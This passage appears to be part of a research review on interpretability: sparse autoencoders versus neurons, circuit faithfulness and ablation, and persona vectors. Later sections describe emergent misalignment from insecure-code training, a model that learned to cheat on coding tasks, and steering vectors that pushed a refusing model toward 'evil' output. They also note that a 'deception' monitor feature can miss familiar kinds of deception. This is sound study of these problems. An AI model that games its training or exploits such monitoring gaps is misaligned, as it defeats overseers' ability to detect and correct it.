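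Sam Marks made a different objection in a discussion of the DeepMind results. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because the test depends on the separate assumption that classifiers generalise better when they use only a few sensible concepts. An SAE also discards part of each activation, so its probes start with less information. Nanda replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that a large one suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He also based his change of view on other evidence, including absorption and failed attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge.

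Marks expects SAEs to be more useful when nobody has labelled data that isolates the concept. For example, a classifier trained on short biographies had learned to rely on gender. Researchers could read the labels on the SAE's features and remove those about gender, without collecting examples in which only gender varied. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Absorption could also limit this method, because a feature for "actress" might still carry some gender information after researchers removed the general gender feature.

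Kantamneni and colleagues cite other positive results, in which SAEs revealed unwanted features in a model of human preferences, and ablating SAE features worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data was scarce. They caution that each study examined one example and that the comparisons varied in quality. Marks and Nanda both still see a role for SAEs in suggesting hypotheses. Such hypotheses can be useful even if the dictionary is incomplete, because researchers can test them on the original model, as they did when they replaced Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

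### Are the neurons readable already?

The usual argument for SAEs assumes that individual neurons mix too many concepts to be studied directly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that this assumption was largely mistaken, and that researchers had blamed superposition for problems that were mostly ordinary and fixable.

In InceptionV1, an image model studied in early interpretability research, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly easy to interpret.

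If networks use superposition, storing unrelated concepts together to save space, neurons in smaller networks should look more arbitrary. According to Cammarata, they were coarser instead. For example, a small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one might have separate neurons for particular kinds. This is strong evidence against superposition in the neurons of these image models, but it doesn't directly show what happens in language models.

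For language models, Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. They count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles":

| Share of neuron poles | Description |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

These figures differ greatly from those of a 2023 OpenAI project, in which Cammarata and colleagues found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure. Models and tools have both changed since then, and so has what counts as a neuron's job. Cammarata thinks many of a neuron's apparently unrelated responses are extensions of an original one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

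The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation must be for the auditors to ignore it, and on what they count as one job. For example, one neuron activates strongly for the Titanic, but its weak activations also include other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata says the figure is a broad indication. A sufficiently imaginative auditor could also connect almost any two responses, so a description should have to predict new ones.

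Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran such tests on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons, or "experts". Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it.

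These results are impressive, but for neurons that rarely fire, most predictions of firing can be wrong even at 95% accuracy. Suppose a neuron fires in 1% of passages and the prediction is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. Out of 10,000 passages, 95 predictions of firing would be correct and 495 would be false, so only about 16% would be right. Random text is also an easy comparison. A harder test would use passages that closely resemble the description but don't activate the neuron.

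Two blog posts by Shone and Dunlap, on work done in an Anthropic research programme, give more support to the case for neurons. The first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", the name shared by the tool (John the Ripper) and the evangelist. An automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

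*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) finds that neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons therefore seem to have much the same weakness as SAE features when a developer has good labels. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

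### The replies to Goodfire

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questioned how far the sparsity result extends by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token if its loss could rise by at most 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% versus 37.9%), but a larger number (about 286,000 versus about 14,000). The model that Tigges and colleagues studied needed 12% of its neurons when the count included an expert that is always active, which their figure of 7.8% had left out.

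A person can't read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token, though software might be able to. Neurons may still compare well with SAEs, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. The critics' measurements don't test whether 90% of neuron poles have one main function, since a model could need many neurons even if each is easy to understand. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the labels.

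testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the findings came from, and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. This is a particularly important question for safety, because a description that works on ordinary text could fail on the inputs that cause trouble.

Part of the dispute may be about different places in the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because compression is more necessary in the residual stream and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, neurons could be mostly interpretable while the residual stream, where researchers train many SAEs, still holds more concepts than it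 has dimensions. A neuron that seems to serve several functions is also weak evidence for superposition, since *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways this can happen.

The evidence now favours trying neurons before training an SAE, at least for questions about what an MLP layer does. It is less clear that neurons can replace SAEs for describing the residual stream.

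### What a label can support

The evidence supports different claims when a feature is active than when it is inactive. If feature 6510 is active at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, a developer could claim that the word probably starts with S, but only for single-word tokens in the spelling prompts that Chanin and colleagues used. The claim should include a measured precision, and a minimum activation strength if weak activations are less reliable. The developer should not conclude that a word doesn't start with S because the feature is inactive.

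For monitoring, the more important question is often whether an inactive feature means the concept is absent. A developer who sees no activity from a "deception" feature may want to conclude that the model is not being deceptive. Absorption could make this inference wrong, because the general feature can stay inactive on specific, familiar kinds of deception, which are the most likely to have their own features. A developer needs labelled examples to measure how often this happens, but could also use them to train an ordinary probe, which will probably work better.

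| Claim | Evidence needed | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is present when the feature is active | Precision on a random sample of activations above a stated strength | Text like the sample, above that strength |
| The concept is absent when the feature is inactive | Recall on labelled examples, including specific and unusual cases | The kinds of cases in the labelled set |
| Changing the feature changes behaviour as the label suggests | Interventions on the original model | The prompts and strengths tested |
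| The dictionary includes every concept that matters | A limit on what the unexplained part of the activation can do | None so far |

The same distinctions apply to neurons. Tigges and colleagues' descriptions work best when a neuron's activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, where the neuron also has most of its influence. There is good evidence for using these descriptions to explain strong activations on ordinary text in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Before using one to explain an activation on a new jailbreak, a researcher would have to check that it still predicts when the neuron fires.

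## Does a circuit found on some prompts explain others?

Researchers usually find a circuit by studying one narrow kind of prompt, then describe it as how the model does a task that covers many more prompts than they tested. The best-studied example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads.

### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied sentences that stop just before a name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. They filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, the model's pre-softmax score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as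 likely as "John". The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

To find the heads responsible, they used path patching. They ran the model on a normal prompt, but replaced one head's output with its output on a matching prompt that had three unrelated names. In ordinary patching the replaced output reaches every later component. In path patching it travels only along chosen routes, such as straight to the final scores, which shows whether a head acts directly or through other heads. Starting from the output and working backwards, they found a chain:

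- "Name mover" heads attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy the name to the output.
- Four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) turn the name movers' attention away from "John".
- Three groups of earlier heads detect that "John" has already appeared, and tell the S-inhibition heads where.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including two heads that push against the right answer and eight backup heads. Wang and colleagues describe it as a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

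### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference. To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over the prompts with unrelated names. These averages preserve the information that a name should come next, but not which name appeared twice. They then applied three criteria.

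A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model, so that

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.

A circuit is complete if removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model always has a similar effect. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. Nobody can check every subset of 26 heads in practice. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, but a search that added heads one at a time to widen it found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09. That is nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference.

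A circuit is minimal if every head v matters at least sometimes. For each v there should be some subset K, not containing v, for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. Every head passed, although the effect was sometimes as small as 1% of the model's logit difference.

A smaller circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full one, so measuring faithfulness alone would not have revealed that the smaller circuit was incomplete. Testing random subsets was enough to reveal this.

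### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all the name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying. Of the eight backup heads they singled out, four already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, but one normally copied the subject instead. The researchers suspect that the backup behavior comes from training with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not test this. *The Hydra Effect* describes similar compensation between layers.

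Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example of the difficulty in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. An input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Ablating either component to zero doesn't change the output, because the other still works, so someone who tested one component at a time might conclude that neither matters. A search for faithful circuits would find three: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring smaller circuits would rule out the third, which is the correct one, and leave the other two.

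Researchers can distinguish the candidate circuits by intervening inside them. If X is 1 and they set A to 0, the full system still outputs 1, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. The circuit with both components gives the right answer every time.

A weak effect from ablating a component is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use it. For the same reason, if a developer removes the components behind a harmful behaviour, other components may restore it.

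### The score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, remeasured the same circuit with small changes to the method. They ablated connections ("edges") instead of whole heads, used replacement values from single prompts instead of averages, or ablated at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's specification. The original method gave a score of 87%, but some variants scored above 100% or below 0%. Ablating edges at specific positions fits the original hypothesis best, and its median score was well over 100%, meaning the isolated circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did.

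A circuit's score, its logit difference as a percentage of the model's, also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5 = 100%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that taking percentages first gave substantially higher scores. They also found that scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts.

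Miller and colleagues argue that there is no single correct ablation, because the choice partly defines the task. They studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, and this test leaves the connection out of the circuit. Replacing the value with zero removes the position information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. For the task with names, replacing values with zeros suits a researcher who wants to include whatever makes the model expect a name at all, while replacing them with averages suits one who takes that expectation as given.

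The same choice can produce a circuit that has little to do with the question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to help it name capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other countries also had almost no effect. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs, and they show no sign of carrying information about any particular capital.

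Two other results show that circuit scores can be misleading. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components, instead of only the chosen connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) used controlled edits to produce pairs of equal-sized circuits in which the one with the better faithfulness score reproduced the intact model's behaviour less well.

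### Prompts that should break the circuit

The three-step algorithm discards repeated names, so it would have nothing to output if both names appeared twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this by inserting a short sentence, such as "Mary was happy", in the middle of the prompt. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time. They also tried prompts that mention Mary three times.

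| Mentions of Mary | Model's logit difference | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 (90%) | Not needed |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 (129%) | 1.62 (77%) |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 (259%) | 0.97 (79%) |

The original circuit did better than the full model on prompts that the circuit's algorithm cannot solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. Only "John" appears twice in the original prompts, so the circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Mary". Running the circuit alone removes the connections from the second "Mary". The heads then detect only that "John" is repeated and suppress it, which happens to give the right answer. In the full model, several of these heads divide their attention between the two repeated names.

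Nainani and colleagues then looked for new circuits and found that the model reuses all 26 heads. The original circuit has 110 edges, and the new ones add 10 for each extra "Mary". They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This fairly describes the components, which do much the same jobs on the new prompts. But the original circuit did not predict the model's behaviour, and its algorithm has no rule for which of two repeated names to suppress. An early head that attends mostly to the first name seems to help determine this, and the model does better when that name is Mary.

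The algorithm still helped Wang and colleagues predict which change to the prompts would cause more errors. They reasoned that a second "Mary" should lead to errors, and on their version of these prompts the model chose the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. Adding another "John" instead reduced the error rate to 0.4%. But the algorithm did not help them predict that the model would still usually choose the right name when "Mary" was repeated.

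The evidence supports the claim that these 26 heads reproduce about 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the 15 templates under the original ablation. The claim should not cover prompts that repeat the indirect object unless the circuit includes the extra edges.

### How often do circuits transfer?

Later studies usually adjust the faithfulness score for what remains when nothing is left of the circuit:

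faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

Here m is a measure of performance, such as the logit difference, and ∅ is the model with the whole circuit ablated too. A circuit that matches the full model's performance scores 1, and one that matches this baseline scores 0.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) used this score to compare variants of four tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The variants of each task differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. For each pair of variants, the researchers found a circuit on each one and tested it on the other.

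| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Any loss of faithfulness larger than the sampling noise counted as a failure, so some of these failures may be small, but others were large. In Qwen, for example, a circuit for recalling the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

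A circuit can score high on faithfulness across a varied dataset even when the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task and looked for a single circuit in Llama. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition, so the search on the mixed data had combined two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for each, then finding a circuit for every group.

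Some circuits carry over well to new prompts. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studied how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Swapping the circuit's activations between singular and plural sentences moved the model's preference 82% of the way to the other verb form with new subjects, and 85% with new verbs. The activations also transferred between most sentence templates, but those from the simplest template did not work well in the others.

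Circuits found on single sentences are less reliable. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), the full model gave the right verb in a sentence about teachers a probability 0.120 higher than the wrong verb. With only the circuit found on that sentence, the difference was 0.072. With a circuit found on a sentence about senators, it was −0.224, meaning the wrong verb was more likely. The circuit from the teachers sentence, however, worked fairly well on the senators sentence.

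### Is there one circuit to find?

Even on fixed prompts, a model may have many circuits that pass the same test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to list every possible circuit.

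They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. The same neuron can be interpreted as different gates. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 3 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", but AND if we count only values above 2.

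They also worked in the other direction, which is the approach behind causal abstraction. They started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that matched them under interventions. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

Some of the 85 circuits differ only by harmless connections, because adding one to a working circuit makes another working circuit. But many of the interpretations use different intermediate steps, so they can't all describe what the network does. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which gives some hope that language models have fewer, but no network in the main experiment had only one.

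*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls non-uniqueness "strong" when two faithful circuits for the same prompts share few connections. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports that researchers have looked for such pairs in large language models by penalising overlap between the circuits.

Yavuz examined small groups of neurons in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. For example, a model asked about the villain of the film whose main character is Simba might answer "Scar". Replacing the values of 12 neurons with their values from a question about the main character made it prefer "Simba". This kind of swap worked for 28 of 32 questions. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. The effects carried over to rephrasings of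 the same question but were much weaker on other questions.

Calling a result "the circuit" usually overstates it, and "a circuit that is sufficient under this ablation" is more accurate. How much this matters depends on whether alternative circuits would lead to different conclusions, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model copies a repeated sequence, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but each worked about as well on the kind of words it wasn't extracted from. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small transformers that did use two mechanisms, so the differences between the Pythia circuits seem to come from the search method rather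 than the model.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) returned to GPT-2 small and the task with names, but varied the method of finding the circuit instead of the words in the prompts. Mahale combined published choices of search method, ablation, metric and other settings in 15,840 ways, of which 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. Mahale also reduced each circuit to a short statement of where the behaviour happens and how many components it involves, and the statements differed for 73.2% of pairs. The behaviour was mainly in early layers for about 48% of the circuits and in late layers for 44%.

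Some of this disagreement comes from comparing large circuits with small ones. Among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs differed in which layers mattered most, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches therefore find some real structure, but two competent analysts could still give a regulator contradictory accounts. Mahale's circuits also showed almost no agreement in a test of their function, unlike those of Makou and colleagues, who may have got a different result because they kept the search method fixed. Both studies used small models and narrow tasks.

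### Attribution graphs and their stand-ins

The graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew for the Dallas prompt avoids one of these problems, because it claims to describe only that prompt. Anyone who wants to apply it to similar prompts has to test it on them. Barez and colleagues propose a measure for paraphrases. If s is the effect of intervening on a component, then

consistency = 1 − Var(s) / E[s²],

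averaged over the original prompts. Effects of 2 and 4 on two paraphrases give 0.9, while effects of 3 and −1 give only 0.2.

Another weakness is that the features leave out part of the computation. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built circuits from SAE features and kept the SAEs' errors as extra nodes. About 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma-2-2B reproduced most of the models' performance at making verbs agree with subjects. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely damaged that performance. To get circuits that people could read in full, the researchers settled for 86 and 223 nodes, with a faithfulness of only 0.21, which means these circuits accounted for about a fifth of the behaviour.

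The most serious concern is that a replacement for part of a model can give the right output by a different computation. Attribution graphs typically rely on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. A transcoder therefore replaces a step of the computation, while an SAE only has to describe an activation. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example in which a transcoder matches the output but computes it differently.

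The true model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i).

Most inputs were random, and a transcoder trained on them learned the right features, one for each sign of each number. Olah then made 5% of the inputs identical copies of p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an additional feature that recognises p and outputs p:

y = p · ReLU(λ p·x − b) + ….

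The true model treats p like any other input. The transcoder learned a new feature for p because training rewards it for using few features, and this one feature can handle p while the correct method needs three. The ordinary features for those three numbers also changed so they stayed inactive on p.

A simplified version with invented weights shows the consequences. It uses only the first three numbers, none of them negative, so the right output is the input itself. Here λ = 1, b = 2, and the ordinary feature for x₁ is ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2), with matching features for x₂ and x₃.

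| Input | Right output | Active features | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | One ordinary feature | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | The feature for p | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | Two ordinary features | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

If the third kind of input is rare in the test data, the transcoder looks accurate. Its explanation of p is wrong even though its output is right. Lowering the first number from 1 to 0.8 should leave the other two outputs at 1, but the transcoder lowers them to 0.9, as if the three numbers depended on one another.

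This difference suggests a remedy. The Jacobians of the true model and the transcoder differ at p, so Olah added a penalty for any mismatch between them:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖².

In the toy model this removed the false feature, though some ordinary features remained slightly distorted. A transcoder could still avoid the penalty by using features that have large weights but are barely active. If real models use superposition, matching the Jacobian exactly may not be desirable, because some of it would reflect interference between features. Olah describes the work as very preliminary, and it doesn't show how often transcoders for language models make this mistake.

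In practice, two things reduce the risk of mistaking the stand-in's method for the original model's. A transcoder has to predict the model's true activations after each layer, which leaves less room for a different method than if only the final answer had to match. Researchers can also test a graph on the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did by replacing Texas with California. The answer changed as predicted, which probably would not have happened if the Texas step had existed only in the stand-in. This result supports the Texas step on that prompt, but not the untested parts of the graph.

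## When does a persona predict what a model will do?

Unlike a circuit, a persona should describe a model's behaviour across many tasks. If a model gives reckless medical advice, for example, a persona description might lead someone to expect reckless advice about ladders too. Whether that inference is sound depends on three claims, which need different evidence:

- A model's behaviours cluster into traits, so one behaviour helps to predict others.
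- A direction among the model's activations tracks a trait.
- Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, selects a character that the model learned in pretraining, when it was learning to predict text.

Behaviours could cluster for reasons unrelated to characters, and a direction could track a trait that the model learned only in post-training.

### Do behaviours cluster?

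*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) used factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions that account for the correlations between many measurements. It found six factors in how agents work and write. The "deliberate" factor, for example, measures how much a model analyses what it has just observed before making its next tool call. These factors describe working style, so they reveal little about honesty or safety.

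Personality questionnaires are worse predictors of a model's behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's answers to a Big Five questionnaire, a standard personality test, carried essentially no information about how its behaviour changed between conditions. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) casts doubt on such profiles more generally.

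A more direct test is to change one trait and measure how others change. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) did this with 24 traits in three models in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They increased each trait with system prompts, examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning (training on sample answers) or reinforcement learning, then measured the other 23. Three clusters accounted for about half the variance. The average effect on other traits was typically about a quarter of the effect on the target trait.

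The side effects of fine-tuning were fairly consistent across models, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between those in one model and those in the others. Correlations between human traits predicted the side effects much less well (0.32), as did Claude Opus 5.5 (about 0.35 at best). Training for cooperation made models less agreeable and more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology would suggest. So the traits do cluster, but predictions based on intuitions about cooperative people would sometimes get even the direction of a side effect wrong.

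### Extracting a persona vector

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find a direction for a trait from its name and a description. The pipeline generates prompts that encourage or discourage the trait and collects the model's responses. Like the refusal direction, the vector is a difference between two average activations, one for responses that show the trait and one for responses that don't. The researchers focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Adding each vector to the activations produced the matching behaviour.

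The reading on a vector before a response began also predicted how strongly the response would show the trait, across system prompts that ranged from discouraging it to encouraging it. Such predictions could be useful for monitoring, but this test is fairly easy, because a vector might do well just by detecting the instruction in the system prompt.

The researchers also used the vectors to predict the effects of training. They estimated how far individual samples from a large collection of real conversations would push a model along each vector. Models trained on the highest-scoring samples showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones, even after another model had filtered out the samples that openly showed the trait. For instance, some requests for romantic role play scored high for sycophancy. Nobody would have had an obvious reason to remove those samples, so this is better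 evidence that the vectors track something about the trait.

### Vectors from early in pretraining

If post-training selects an existing character, directions for that character's traits should exist before post-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions in 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. A model doesn't reliably follow instructions during pretraining, so they described a character called Alex and had the model continue the text. They kept only coherent continuations that fitted the description.

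Usable trait vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, when the model could not yet write well enough for the method to work. The vectors worked better for some traits than others, and the one for humour barely worked even at the end.

Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. Post-training weakened the effect of the "evil" and "sycophantic" vectors mainly during training on preferences between answers, and the reinforcement learning that followed changed little.

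This is good evidence that post-training reuses directions from pretraining, but weaker evidence about how much of the Assistant's behaviour depends on them, because some of the effects were modest. In one test, steering raised the average "evil" score from 1.5 to about 13 out of 100. In Apertus-8B, another open model, "evil" vectors extracted during most of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version.

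### An audit of 53 traits

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tried to extract vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It classified each trait by how strongly the unsteered model showed it, scored from 0 to 100, and by how much the strongest steering raised that score.

| Label | Unsteered score | Gain from steering | Traits in Qwen3-8B | Traits in gpt-oss-20b |
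|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable | Below 70 | 10 or more | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable | Below 70 | 10 or less, or no usable vector | 1 | 6 |

All nine traits related to work as an agent, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models, and steering barely changed them. Steering strengthened styles such as hyperbole the most. The effects of steering also don't simply add up. When the researchers steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, both traits stayed strong in 64 of 171 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both weakened in 40.

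"Evil" was among the intractable traits in gpt-oss-20b. The model refused when the system prompt asked for evil responses, so it produced none to average into a vector. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted the vector from a public variant of the model that prioritizes completing a task over honesty and consent. Adding this vector to the original model raised its average "evil" score to as much as 62. When the original model still refused with the vector added, its written reasoning started towards harmful content and then switched to a refusal.

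An auditor who finds no vector for a trait therefore can't conclude that the model lacks it. The standard method may be most likely to miss the traits that safety training suppresses most strongly. But Zeng and colleagues did not test random vectors of the same length, so some of the effect may come from disrupting the model in general. They also used gpt-oss-20b itself as the judge.

### Selecting a character

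In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code also made it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models. GPT-4.1's answers to unrelated questions scored 93 out of 100 for alignment before the extra training, 42 after training on insecure code, and 94 after training on secure code.

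The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, offers an explanation. Each post-training example acts as evidence about which of the characters from pretraining the Assistant is. If this worked exactly like Bayesian updating, then

P(character | question, answer) ∝ P(answer | question, character) × P(character).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant initially has a 98% chance of being a competent helper and a 2% chance of being a saboteur. Without being asked, the helper writes insecure code 1% of the time and the saboteur 50% of the time. After one insecure example, the odds of helper to saboteur are 0.98 × 0.01 to 0.02 × 0.5, which is about even. After two, the probability of a saboteur is 98%. A saboteur would also give bad answers to questions that have nothing to do with code.

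If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would probably have written it, so the example would not have been evidence for either one. Anthropic tested a version of this prediction with a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and became broadly misaligned. When the training prompts explicitly asked the model to cheat, the broader misalignment disappeared.

Evidence from model internals also fits this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment training in four open models strengthened sparse autoencoder features related to deception, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, and weakened features related to the assistant's identity. Steering with a single feature could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, or bring misaligned models nearly back to normal. When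 the researchers traced these features to pretraining text, they found recurring stories about villains.

Two training experiments give more direct support. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories about pairs of characters with opposing behaviours. When a later conversation contained the trigger for those behaviours, the assistant acted like the character that more closely resembled an assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added text about a desired persona to pretraining. Before post-training, this model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the difference appeared only after post-training, as expected if post-training brings out a character the model has already learned.

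Harmful training also seems to damage the model's ability to play characters, as well as changing which one it plays. If it only changed which character the Assistant is, the model should still play other characters as well as before. Costa and Vicente had models answer a questionnaire about moral values in the roles of 100 different people. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before the extra training, 48% after training on secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code. A given role's answers also became less consistent when the researchers repeated a question. Training on secure code caused much of this inconsistency too, but the models showed no detectable loss of general knowledge.

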